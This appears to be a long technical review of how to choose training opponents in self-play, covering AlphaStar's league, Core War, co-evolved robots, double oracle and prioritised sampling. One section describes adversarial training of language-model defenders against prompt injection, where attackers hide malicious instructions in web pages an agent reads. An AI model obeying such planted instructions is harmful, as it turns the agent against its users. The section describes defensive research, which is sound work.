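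DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 per cent of ranked human players at StarCraft II, a strategy game with many rock-paper-scissors relationships between armies. It trained in a league, a growing pool that included frozen checkpoints of several learners. The main agents played 35 per cent of their games against their current selves and 50 per cent against past members of the league, favouring those they found hard to beat. They played the other 15 per cent against past opponents that had exposed their flaws and earlier versions of themselves that they could no longer beat.

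The league also included agents whose only task was to find weaknesses in others, so AlphaStar's success can't be attributed to old opponents alone. DeepMind's ablations, smaller experiments that remove or replace one component at a time, are more informative. Agents trained by plain self-play earned a high rating against a set of test opponents, but they were more forgetful, which DeepMind measured by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. An average rating can hide this weakness because a single forgotten opponent barely affects the average.

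### Digital Red Queen

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, directly varied the number of old opponents. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors compete to be the last one running in a simulated computer's memory. The warriors take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior can eliminate a rival by writing an invalid instruction where the rival is about to read its next one. Because instructions and data share the same memory, a warrior can also copy itself or overwrite its own code.

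The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. An evolutionary search tested each change in battle. To keep the candidates varied, the search saved the best warrior for each combination of the number of parallel processes a warrior started and the amount of memory it used.

The first experiment used fixed opponents. For each of 294 human-written warriors, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate 1,000-step search for a program that could beat it. As a group, the evolved programs defeated or tied 96.3 per cent of the human warriors, but the average program defeated or tied only 27.9 per cent, because each had mostly learned to beat the one opponent it trained against.

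The second experiment consisted of 96 runs of many rounds, each run beginning with a different human warrior. In every round, Kumar and colleagues searched for a new warrior that did well in a battle against the champions of the last K rounds, all fighting at once. With K = 1 the only opponent was the latest champion, and with K = 10 there were up to ten. They then tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human warriors and defined a champion's generality as the share it defeated or tied.

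Raising K from 1 to 10 also reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among sets of three champions by 77 per cent. This is direct evidence that old opponents suppress cycling. But part of the reduction may simply be due to successive champions resembling one another more, because replacing one of ten old champions in a battle changes the task only a little.

The results for generality give less support to keeping old opponents. Average generality rose over the rounds at every value of K, including K = 1, so the experiment does not show that the gain required older opponents. One of the best warriors defeated 80 per cent of the human programs. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a small set of opponents can make warriors more general if the set keeps changing.

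It does not show that memory was unnecessary either. At every value of K, each round's search started from all previous champions. With K = 1, old champions no longer served as opponents, but the search could still build on their code and skills. Each round also added more search, which may explain some of the improvement.

As the 96 runs progressed, warriors from different runs developed more similar patterns of results against the human programs, although their code remained as different as before. The trend was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. It suggests that warriors were moving towards a general-purpose way of playing, not just learning the habits of their own ancestors. But high generality is no evidence that a champion could withstand a dedicated attacker.

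### Which old opponents to keep

A hall of fame keeps every champion, including those that no longer have anything to teach. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared it with three more selective methods. They evolved simulated wheeled robots in a walled arena three metres square, where predators had to catch prey quickly and prey had to avoid capture. Each method had ten runs and the same amount of simulated experience. The methods were:

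- **Hall of fame:** the algorithm saves the best robot of each generation and draws ten opponents at random from the archive.
- **Pruned archive:** the archive holds at most 25,000 robots, and the algorithm removes those that do no better than another member against opponents from any period.
- **Shared archive:** ten separate populations add robots to a single archive, which makes its members more varied.
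- **Generalist:** there is no archive. Each side has a population of 80, from which the algorithm copies ten robots and trains the copies against ten strong opponents. It then tests the copies against all 80 opponents, and a copy replaces one of the worst robots only if it outperforms it.

Simione and Nolfi designed the Generalist method to reject what they call opportunistic changes, which improve an agent's results against its training opponents but worsen its results against others. The method works like a validation set in ordinary machine learning, which is data a programmer holds back to check that a model has not merely memorised the rest.

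At the end, Nolfi and Pagliuca chose one predator and one prey champion from every run and matched all 40 predators against all 40 prey. Nearly all of each champion's opponents came from other runs, so it had not faced them before. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Method | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Pruned archive | 0.34 | 0.55 |
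| Shared archive | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The Generalist robots did significantly better than all the others. The shared archive was significantly better than the plain hall of fame, but pruning the archive made no significant difference. Keeping old opponents did not fully prevent forgetting. If robots keep improving without forgetting, the older an opponent is, the easier they should find it to beat. This was consistently true of the final hall-of-fame robots only over the last four of ten periods, but it was true of the Generalist robots over all ten.

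This comparison is evidence against keeping old opponents indiscriminately. It is weaker evidence on whether to keep any, because all four methods included some protection against forgetting and none trained only against current rivals. The Generalist method can also retain old robots, since a robot stays in the population until a better one replaces it. Its advantage might come from selecting robots by performance, from the stronger training opponents or from the final test against all 80.

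Even the best robots had specific flaws. One Generalist predator was effective against most prey but spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it. Good average performance against unfamiliar opponents didn't rule out a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

Another approach is to select opponents that pose different challenges. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, ran a tournament in each generation and chose opponents against which the other side's members ranked in different orders. In Pong and two chasing games, this produced better and more varied strategies than choosing opponents by how they behaved. However, they aimed to discover many strategies, not to train one robust agent.

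### Pools of past selves in recent systems

Ding's badminton experiment compares recent and older opponents more directly. For the first 3 million training steps, agents played mostly against the latest checkpoints. Ding then continued training with five runs under the same rule and five that drew 70 per cent of opponents from a broad range of past checkpoints, with some preference for newer ones. Agents that met mostly recent opponents stopped improving at around 3 million steps, whereas those with the broader pool improved until 5 or 6 million.

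This supports keeping older checkpoints in the pool, with two reservations. The broader draw also raised the share of rule-of-thumb players from 5 to 10 per cent, so the older checkpoints may not account for all of the improvement. The ratings also came from games against frozen checkpoints from the same project, which makes them better evidence of progress within the project than of robustness against players developed differently.

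*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, which trains simulated robots in games such as sumo, boxing and air hockey, relies more heavily on recent opponents, choosing the latest checkpoint 60 to 80 per cent of the time. After 70,000 updates, the final agents won or drew more than half of their games against every earlier checkpoint tested, so they showed no severe forgetting. Four people also played the sumo agent and won only two of their 20 games. All these agents trained with a pool, so the results don't show how they would have done without one.

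Each old checkpoint in such a pool gets very few games. The system saves one every 2,000 updates, so it has about 35 by the end. If the latest is the opponent in 70 per cent of games, each of the others gets about 0.9 per cent. By the earlier calculation, a single checkpoint with so few games can prevent only very lopsided losses. Checkpoints with the same style have more influence together, because their games add up. The learner is therefore much better protected against a style that lasted for half of training than against one that appeared briefly, even if the brief one is more dangerous.

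Keeping old opponents in the pool doesn't always make training stable, either. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained small humanoid robots to play one-on-one football. The robots first learned to score against an untrained opponent that fell over almost at once. They then played against earlier versions of themselves, chosen at random with equal probability. The final agent played well on real robots, but Haarnoja and colleagues report that learning was sometimes unstable and suggest that training a population of agents might have helped.

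### Past attackers of language models

Safety training for language models can have the same structure. An attacker model writes inputs intended to make a defender model misbehave. The defender is the learner, and it can forget how to resist methods the attacker has stopped using.

ARLAS, a system from 2025, applies the hall-of-fame idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in the web pages that an AI agent reads. The attacker learns to do this through training, and to prevent cycling, the agent trains against all the attacker's earlier checkpoints as well as the current one. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives more freedom to the attacker, which can invent the user's request, the tool descriptions and the information the tools return. But it trains the current attacker against the current defender, without a pool of earlier attackers.

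A pool can also consist of agents that are learning at the same time. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that learned prompt injection by attacking a varied population of defenders that were training alongside it. OpenAI then used this attacker to train GPT-5.6. Such a population exposes the attacker to different defences, but the defenders can all abandon an old defence as they learn, whereas a frozen checkpoint keeps it.

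In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a single language model plays both attacker and defender. The system stores cases in which the defender failed and later replays them, giving priority to those on which the defender scored badly and those it has seldom replayed. ARLAS keeps old attackers instead, which takes more resources because each one is another language model to store and run. But a stored attack has fixed wording, so a defender might learn to recognise that wording and remain vulnerable to the method behind it. An old attacker can use the same method to write new attacks.

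## The case for training against the strongest opponents

A learner that trains against a pool of old opponents plays many of its games against ones it already beats. Critics think most of these games are wasted or even harmful. Their best argument comes from game theory and applies to two-player zero-sum games, such as chess and two-player poker.

### The minimax argument

The argument has four steps:

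1. The designer doesn't know whom the learner will meet. Training can maximise its average payoff against a given mixture of opponents, but Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that it may be impossible to identify the right mixture, or there may not be one.
2. A minimax strategy works without this knowledge. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the most a player can guarantee itself equals the least its opponent can hold it to. As *Approximate exploitability* (2020) sets out, a minimax strategy π* therefore satisfies u(π*, σ) ≥ v for every opponent σ, where v is the value of the game.
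3. "Every opponent" includes the weak ones. In a symmetric game, a minimax player at least breaks even on average against a beginner, a champion or an attacker who has studied it for months.
4. How far a learner falls short of this guarantee depends only on the opponent that hurts it most. Suppose its wins minus losses per 100 games are +90, +60 and −20 against three opponents. Improving the +90 to +95 leaves the worst case at −20, while improving the −20 to −10 halves the worst loss. Training should therefore concentrate on finding the opponents that do the most harm.

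In this argument, the "strongest" opponent is the one that does the most damage to the learner being trained, even if it has a poor record against everyone else. In the earlier example of four checkpoints, D most needed practice against A, which was old and weak. So the argument allows training against old opponents, but only if the learner still struggles against them.

A minimax player can beat poor players, not just draw with them. *Student of Games* (2021) describes minimax play as perfect defence that can also win when the opponent makes mistakes. Whether it wins depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, no throw is a mistake against a player who mixes all three evenly, but a poker player who folds an unbeatable hand loses money against anyone. Rudolph and colleagues add that, in complex games, even agents somewhat short of minimax play tend to win reliably.

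### How a weak opponent can make a learner worse

Suppose half the opponents in a rock-paper-scissors pool play the minimax mixture and the other half always throw rock. The table shows the learner's average score for each throw.

| Learner's throw | Against the mixture | Against always rock | Against the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Scissors | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

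The best response to the pool is to throw paper every time, which scores 0.5 per game against the pool but loses every game to scissors. A learner that began with the even mixture would go from an exploitability of 0 to 1, the highest possible, while its training results steadily improved. Cutting the rock player's share to one game in a hundred would slow this down, but paper would still be the best response.

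Removing the rock player wouldn't solve the problem. Every throw averages zero against the minimax mixture alone, so even though that opponent plays perfectly, it gives the learner no reason to adopt the mixture or keep it. The learner needs an opponent that punishes it for becoming predictable.

If the pool keeps the rock player, it needs both a scissors player and a paper player to stop rewarding a predictable learner. Adding only the scissors player, with equal shares for all three opponents, lowers paper's average to zero. But rock then averages one third, so the learner switches to rock. With the paper player added and all four in equal shares, every throw averages zero, so the pool rewards neither predictable nor unpredictable play.

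The double oracle algorithm, from 2003, solves this by calculating how much weight each strategy should have. It keeps a list of strategies, and repeatedly computes the minimax mixture over the list and adds the best response to that mixture. If the list begins with rock, the algorithm adds paper and then scissors. The minimax mixture is then one third of each, and the algorithm stops because no response gains anything against it. Rock is still on the list, but it does no harm because the algorithm, rather than the designer, sets how often it appears.

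The drawback is the computation each addition requires. In a large game, finding a best response means training a new agent, and this version of the method is called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Zhang and Sandholm (2024) say in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that tens or hundreds of additions are usually enough to reach strong play, but they prove that some games need exponentially many.

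In one of their examples, two players each choose a number in secret. The larger number scores 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The minimax strategy is to choose the largest number allowed, but an algorithm that always adds the opponent that does the most damage to its list gets there extremely slowly. If the largest number on the list is 500, the algorithm adds 501, because it earns the double score, and then 502. If the players write their numbers as 20 binary digits, there are about a million to choose from, and an algorithm that starts halfway up needs more than 500,000 additions.

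### Dedicated exploiters

A designer can train an exploiter, an opponent whose only task is to find flaws in the current learner, instead of waiting for a harmful opponent to turn up. Once the exploiter wins often enough, the designer adds a frozen copy of it to the pool, and the learner trains against that copy. An exploiter can be a poor player in general, since it only needs one strategy that beats the learner.

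*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes two kinds of exploiter in AlphaStar's league. Main exploiters played against the current main agents, the learners DeepMind meant to use. League exploiters looked for strategies that no other agent in the league could beat. In a smaller experiment, main agents trained without exploiters had an Elo rating of 1540 against a set of test opponents. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. The total gain was 284 points, and on the usual Elo scale a lead of that size means winning about 84 per cent of games. These ratings measure average results rather than resistance to a new attacker.

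An exploiter's trick has little effect if the learner rarely meets it. Vinyals and colleagues therefore gave past opponents more weight the more likely the learner was to lose to them, and no weight if it always beat them. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a set of tests based on a simple fighting game, includes a version of this rule without exploiters. The learner plays its current self in 80 per cent of games. In the rest it plays past checkpoints, each weighted by the square root of the learner's loss rate against it. If the learner beats three checkpoints 99, 75 and 19 per cent of the time, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the hardest checkpoint gets nine times as many games as the easiest.

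Exploiters take a lot of compute to train. Nine of the twelve agents learning in AlphaStar's league were exploiters, and each agent trained for 44 days on 32 specialised processors. Although the league was built to find the most damaging opponents, its exploiters also needed weaker ones to train against. A main exploiter that won less than 20 per cent of its games against the current main agent trained some of the time against earlier versions of that agent, mostly ones it beat about half the time.

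As the learner improves, exploiters can stop finding weaknesses in it. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues report seeing this when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league in 2023. Their system, ROA-Star, keeps AlphaStar's kind of exploiter and adds others that each pursue a particular strategy, either one that already works well for the main agent or one that the main agent has barely explored. It also trains agents to infer their opponent's plans.

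After ten days of training, both main agents played every agent from both leagues. The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70 per cent of its games on average but only 1 per cent against its toughest opponent. ROA-Star won 84 per cent on average and 44 per cent against its toughest opponent. The minimax argument concerns the worst case. Better exploiters account for only part of the gain. In five-day tests against other main agents, better exploiters alone raised the worst-case win rate from 6 to 21 per cent, inferring the opponent's plans alone raised it to 19 per cent, and the two together raised it to 50 per cent.

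Exploiters that learn faster may help too. In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play the sword-fighting game For Honor, where an exploiter normally gets feedback only at the end of a duel. They also rewarded the exploiter after every action for lowering the main agent's estimate of its own prospects. In about 100 hours, a league trained this way produced 16 successful exploiters, compared with 13 in a league without the extra reward. The first league's main agent won 80 per cent of duels against the second's.

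But the number of exploiters can't be the whole explanation. A third league, which penalised exploiters for being hit, also produced more exploiters than the ordinary league, yet its main agent lost two thirds of its duels against the ordinary league's main agent. Each result comes from the best of three runs, and the main agents faced only one another, not newly trained attackers.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, tested their learners against new attackers. At each update, their method calculates which small change in the other agents' actions would hurt the learner most, then trains the learner as if they had made that change, so it needs no separately trained exploiters. In four simple simulated games, these learners earned more reward than learners trained without the worst-case assumption when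 both faced attackers trained from scratch. If the change is too large, learners may fail to learn good strategies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that with small changes, the method finds only threats close to the other agents' current behaviour, so a drastically different opponent might still succeed.

### Training only against the current self

Without exploiters, the strongest opponent readily available is often the learner's latest version. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) tested whether older versions are worth including when training time is short. Big 2 is a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of all their cards. Patwa compared three sets of training opponents: the learner's current version, a mixture of current and saved versions, and a hand-written player called Smart.

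Each learner trained for 320,000 games. It then played 1,000 games against three copies of each test opponent, so a player as good as its opponents would win 25 per cent. Among the test opponents, Random chooses any legal play, Greedy makes the weakest play available, and Smart follows more careful rules. Patwa trained learners with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in limited steps, and Monte Carlo Q, which learns to predict the score each play will lead to.

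| Algorithm | Training opponents | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO | Checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO | Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Current self | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Checkpoints | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

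Learners trained against their current selves did best in every column, even against Smart, the opponent the Smart-only learners had practised against. Patwa suggests that games against old checkpoints use experience on mistakes the learner has already corrected, while games against the current version expose mistakes it still makes. Smart always makes the same play in the same situation, so training against it may show the learner too narrow a range of positions.

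The evidence for this explanation is limited. Each result comes from a single training run, and with 1,000 test games, the gap between 43.5 and 40.6 per cent could plausibly be chance. The learners also had different amounts of data, because the algorithm learned from all four players' decisions in current self-play but ignored those of the old versions in checkpoint self-play. The current-self learner could therefore have had up to four times as much experience from the same number of games, which might explain its advantage even if stale mistakes had no effect.

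Training was also short, and Patwa accepts that variety might improve robustness in longer training. Ding's badminton agents are consistent with this, since they gained from a broader pool later in training. The Big 2 results also don't show how the learners would perform against a trained attacker, because all three test opponents follow fixed rules.

Rudolph and colleagues provide much stronger evidence on exploitability. They used five two-player games with hidden information, including a dice-bluffing game and versions of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. These games are small enough for a computer to find the best possible attacker exactly. Across 7,000 training runs, neither neural fictitious self-play, which learns an average of past strategies, nor PSRO did better than PPO and two similar algorithms playing against current copies of themselves. PSRO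 did badly in most of the games, which is also evidence against one compute-intensive way of seeking out harmful opponents.

Plain self-play ought to cycle in such games. Rudolph and colleagues attribute the good results to the fact that all three algorithms limit the size of each update and reward the learner for some unpredictability. In rock-paper-scissors, such a reward pushes the learner back towards playing each move equally often. It also makes the opponent more random, because the opponent is a copy of the learner, so these agents were not training against the opponent that would exploit them most.

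Rudolph and colleagues caution that they tested only the original versions of the two older methods, for only 10 million steps. Four of the five games also resemble one another. But work on the simpler approach has continued, and *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a self-play method with at least 15 per cent lower exploitability than several other methods of this type.

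Results on language models also support training against opponents that improve alongside the learner. Wallace and colleagues found that defenders became more robust to prompt injection when their attackers kept learning than when the attackers were frozen.

### Where the minimax argument stops

The guarantee applies only to an exact minimax strategy, which finite training rarely produces in a large game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers froze agents trained by several methods in a two-player fighting game, then trained an exploiter against each. Every exploiter eventually won more than half its games, including those against agents trained in a league or with PSRO. Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently by blocking and timing their low kicks well.

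The theorem also describes only the strategy a learner should end up with, not which opponents will help it get there. Facing the most harmful opponent from the start can cause disengagement, and learners trained against RARL's full-strength adversary were, on average, less able to resist a new attacker than learners trained with no adversary. So someone can accept the minimax argument and still start training with weaker opponents.

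With three or more players, the guarantee may be useless. Suppose three players vote to eliminate one of the three. The other two can always eliminate the learner, however it votes, so every strategy has the same worst case and minimax gives no reason to prefer one over another. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that planning for the worst case and playing an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, coincide in two-player zero-sum games but can differ with more players. Patwa's results concern how to use a limited budget, and they don't test the minimax guarantee because Big 2 has four players.

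In cooperative games, the worst-case partner sabotages the task, so Lauffer and colleagues restricted their adversaries. Games that mix cooperation and competition raise a related problem. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained language models to divide goods between themselves. In one version without communication, agents that trained without a stored collection of other agents settled into greedy play and earned little. Having the collection did not make agents robust when they used an ordinary learning rule.

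Finally, a minimax strategy may win less than it could against bad players. *StratFormer* (2026), a poker program that adapts to its opponents, did better than equilibrium play against 8 of 12 flawed opponents. Its average gain over all 12 was 0.106 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets), and its gain against one wildly aggressive player was 0.821. The program lost only 0.050 against an equilibrium player, but an attacker trained to exploit its adjustments might win much more.

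An agent meant to exploit its opponents' mistakes needs to train against opponents that make them. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) therefore trains its poker agent against three groups: a league of the agent's best-rated versions, hand-made players with specific faults such as too much aggression or caution, and a wide range of the agent's past versions. The past versions add mistakes that the designers didn't think to include.

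## How strong should an opponent be?

The minimax argument is a reason to train against opponents that the learner still loses to, while curricula begin with opponents it can beat. Many designers look for opponents in between, which the learner beats about half the time. Their reasoning is statistical and applies to almost any game.

### Why even matches are informative

Suppose a learner scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and wins a fraction p of its games against some opponent. Its expected score is p, so a win is 1 − p better than expected and a loss is p worse. In reinforcement learning, these differences are the advantages that drive each update. Squaring them and weighting each by how often it occurs gives the variance of the result:

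p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variance is highest at p = 0.5, at 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. It is still 0.21 at p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, so a roughly even opponent is nearly as good as an exactly even one.

Variance alone doesn't produce learning. If two players toss a coin to decide the game, the result has a variance of 0.25, but neither player learns anything. Evenly matched games are informative because their results are usually the most sensitive to a small difference in skill. Suppose an improvement raises the learner's odds of winning by a fifth against every opponent. The table shows the effect on its win rate, and roughly how many games it would take for the gain to be twice the typical error due to chance.

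| Win rate before | Variance | Win rate after | Games needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 54.5% | 480 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 91.5% | 1,550 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99.2% | 14,500 |

A learning algorithm has to infer from noisy results which changes in play helped. It needs about 30 times as many games to do this against an opponent it beats 99 per cent of the time as against one as strong as itself.

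However, the calculation assumes that an improvement helps equally against every opponent, and repairing a specific flaw may not. Suppose a chess program beats a beginner in 99 games out of 100 and loses the other because the beginner happens to play an odd opening. If the program's equals never try that opening, a million games against them won't reveal the flaw, but an attacker who knew about it could win every game. By the variance formula, a game against the beginner is worth only a twenty-fifth as much as a game against an equal, yet the ten losses in every thousand games against the beginner might be the most useful results in all of training.

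### Prioritised fictitious self-play

The usual way to put these ideas into practice is prioritised fictitious self-play, which Vinyals and colleagues introduced for AlphaStar. It draws opponents from a pool of frozen players, as ordinary fictitious self-play does, but the draw depends on the learner's results. If x is the learner's win rate against an opponent, the probability of drawing that opponent is f(x) divided by the sum of f over the whole pool. The designer chooses the weighting function f, and AlphaStar used two:

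- The hard rule, f(x) = (1 − x)ᵏ, favours opponents that usually beat the learner. A higher k concentrates the draw on the hardest ones, and k = 0 makes all opponents equally likely.
- The even rule, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents that the learner beats about half the time. It is the same formula as the variance.

For a pool of three opponents, the two rules give these shares of the games:

| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Even rule | Hard rule with k = 2 |
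|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 1% |
| 50% | 58% | 23% |
| 10% | 21% | 76% |

The even rule gives the same weight to an opponent that the learner nearly always beats as to one that nearly always beats the learner. This matters when a pool contains a single exploiter. Suppose the learner wins 90 per cent of its games against 99 opponents and 10 per cent against one exploiter. A uniform draw and the even rule each give the exploiter 1 per cent of the games, while the hard rule with k = 2 gives it 45 per cent. That share shrinks as the learner repairs the flaw, falling to 20 per cent once the learner wins half its games against the exploiter.

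Vinyals and colleagues made the hard rule their default for this reason, and describe it as a smooth approximation to optimising for the worst case. But an opponent the learner never beats gets the highest possible weight under this rule, which can cause disengagement. They therefore used the even rule in AlphaStar for struggling main agents and for main exploiters.

Both rules can also act on out-of-date win rates. If the learner has won every recorded game against an opponent, both rules stop choosing that opponent, so the learner could forget how to beat it without the win rate changing. DeepMind avoided this by running separate evaluation games throughout training. Giving every opponent a minimum weight also helps, and the card-game league in *Alpha-Kitten* does this along with using the even rule.

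One of DeepMind's ablations tested prioritisation on one map, without exploiters. The table shows each method's Elo rating and the learner's lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training. The win rate is a measure of forgetting.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1519 | 46% |
| Past players, drawn uniformly | 1143 | 69% |
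| Past players, prioritised | 1273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half prioritised past players | 1540 | 71% |

Prioritisation raised the rating by 130 points over a uniform draw but made almost no difference to forgetting, which suggests that keeping old opponents prevented forgetting regardless of how they were chosen. Training against the current self, always an even match, led to a far higher rating than training only against past players. Combining the two gave the highest rating and the least forgetting. But DeepMind didn't compare the hard rule with the even rule here, so the experiment can't show which is better for choosing past opponents.

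### Skill ratings and regret

Before AlphaStar, DeepMind matched agents by skill when training them to play Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game Quake III Arena. A population of 30 agents trained together. The system rated each agent from its results and tended to choose teammates and opponents with similar ratings. The trained agents won more often than strong human players, but matchmaking was only one part of the method. The system also replaced weak agents with altered copies of better ones, and agents learned their own internal rewards.

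A rating summarises results against everyone, so two players with similar ratings aren't necessarily an even match. In the earlier example of four checkpoints, D's average result was closest to C's, so a matchmaker that relied on averages would pair them. But A was the more even opponent, because D won 40 per cent of its games against A and 70 per cent against C. Prioritised fictitious self-play uses the win rate for each pair of players, so it would favour A under either rule.

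Even a pairwise win rate doesn't distinguish an opponent that nobody could beat often from one that the learner ought to beat. Suppose the learner wins 10 per cent of its games against each of two opponents, and the best possible player would win 15 per cent against the first and 90 per cent against the second. The hard rule weights the two opponents equally, although the learner has little room to improve against the first. The learner's regret, its shortfall from the best possible result, is 5 percentage points against the first and 80 against the second.

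MAESTRO, a method in Samvelyan's thesis, uses regret to choose an opponent and an environment together. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a list of environments in which the learner's regret against it was high. In a laser-tag game and a car-racing game, Samvelyan found that the hardest opponent on average and the hardest environment on average don't necessarily make the hardest combination. For example, a rival car might be easy to pass on most tracks but very hard to pass on one with sharp bends. The drawback is that the algorithm can count wins but has to estimate regret, because nobody knows how well the best possible player would do.

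### Recent uses of prioritised sampling

The hard rule is now common, and *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies it with k = 2. Three simulated drones with nets pursue a fourth, and each side plays half its episodes against the other side's latest version and half against prioritised past versions. The study replaces the win rate with a score that is higher for quicker catches. If the evader crashes by itself, the pursuers get the full score of 1, which gives that evader a weight of zero for the episode. Evaders that tend to crash therefore seldom appear in the pursuers' training.

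The researchers compared these pursuers with two other teams, one trained only against the latest evader and one trained only against a scripted evader that flies away from its pursuers. The table shows how often each team caught each of two evaders within ten seconds. The learned evader had trained against scripted pursuers, so none of the three teams had met it.

| Pursuers' training opponents | Caught the scripted evader | Caught the unfamiliar learned evader |
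|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader only | 65.2% | 43.9% |
| Latest evader only | 69.3% | 62.5% |
| Latest and prioritised past evaders | 88.1% | 91.3% |

The team trained against prioritised opponents did best even against the scripted evader, the only opponent the first team had practised against. Each figure comes from 10,000 episodes, so chance in the test games can't explain the gaps, though differences between training runs might explain part of them. The comparison also lacks a team that drew past evaders uniformly, so the gain might come from including past evaders in the pool rather than from prioritising them.

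*FootsiesGym*, whose milder version of the rule corresponds to k = ½, also tests agents against trained attackers. In five training runs per method, agents trained with this rule on average beat unfamiliar opponents trained by three other self-play methods. The researchers then trained new attackers against every agent. The prioritised agents resisted these attackers significantly better than agents from one of the other methods, but they were not significantly harder to exploit than agents trained by plain self-play with PPO. The researchers did little tuning of any method, so they make no firm claim about which is best.

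Sometimes prioritisation makes no visible difference. *Syllabus* (2024), a software library for training curricula, compared plain, fictitious and prioritised self-play in a laser-tag game. All three did equally well against an opponent that moved at random, which is an easy test. The pool also held very few past versions to choose from, because the system saved a copy of the agent only once every 800 updates in a run of 4,000. The researchers suggest that any benefit might need longer training to appear.

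### Perfect, fallible and random trainers

A more direct approach than weighting the opponents in a pool is to train the same program against opponents of different strengths and compare the results. Susan Epstein did this with two-player board games in *Toward an Ideal Trainer* (1994). Her trainers included perfect players, fallible players that sometimes moved at random, and players that always moved at random.

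None of these was ideal. A perfect trainer led the program repeatedly through the same few lines of play, which left it poorly prepared for opponents that played differently. A possible reason is that some situations never arise against perfect play. In noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect opponent never allows a winning position, so a learner that faces no other kind gets no practice at finishing off a win.

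Epstein found that adding random moves to the training games took the program into more positions but was unreliable preparation, because random errors may not lead to the positions that matter most. Letting the program direct its own training could also miss important situations. The most effective method, which she called lesson and practice training, combined expert guidance with practice that the program directed itself.

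Epstein recommended training with play at many levels. This is evidence against relying only on the strongest opponent, but it doesn't show which strength is best, because a trainer that makes more mistakes is both weaker and more varied.

### From random play to tree search

A much more recent experiment covers a wider range of strengths. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2-7B, to play six games, including Connect Four, Nim and a simple form of poker. It played against either a program that moved at random, a copy of itself, or a tree-search program, which simulates possible continuations before each move and generally plays better with more simulations. The researchers limited the tree search to 5, 10, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 simulations.

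In their training method, SCO-PAL, the model first plays 1,000 games of each type against the chosen opponent. For each move the model made in a given position, the method then calculates the share of games with that move that the model won. Finally, the model learns to imitate moves with a win rate above one half, and a further round of training makes good moves more likely and bad ones less likely.

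The table shows the model's average win rate before training, counting a draw as half a win, and the variance that p(1 − p) would give.

| Opponent | Model's win rate | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 56.6% | 0.246 |
| Itself | About 50% | 0.250 |
| Tree search, 5 simulations | 35.2% | 0.228 |
| Tree search, 1,000 simulations | 5.4% | 0.051 |

Self-play improved the model more than training against random play or tree search, and training against tree search helped less as the search became stronger. Each trained model played against random play, the strongest tree search and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Self-play raised the model's average win rate from 32.2 to 50.1 per cent, and its win rate against GPT-4 from 28.4 to 54.8 per cent. These tests measure average results against a few fixed opponents, none of which was trained to beat the model.

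The poor results with strong search fit the variance argument, but the gap between self-play and random play doesn't. The random opponent's variance was 98 per cent of the maximum, so by that argument it should have been almost as useful as self-play. The researchers point instead to the range of moves in the training data. The model tried fewer different moves against very weak and very strong opponents, because one side could keep winning in the same way. Self-play also gave the most balanced mixture of good and bad moves.

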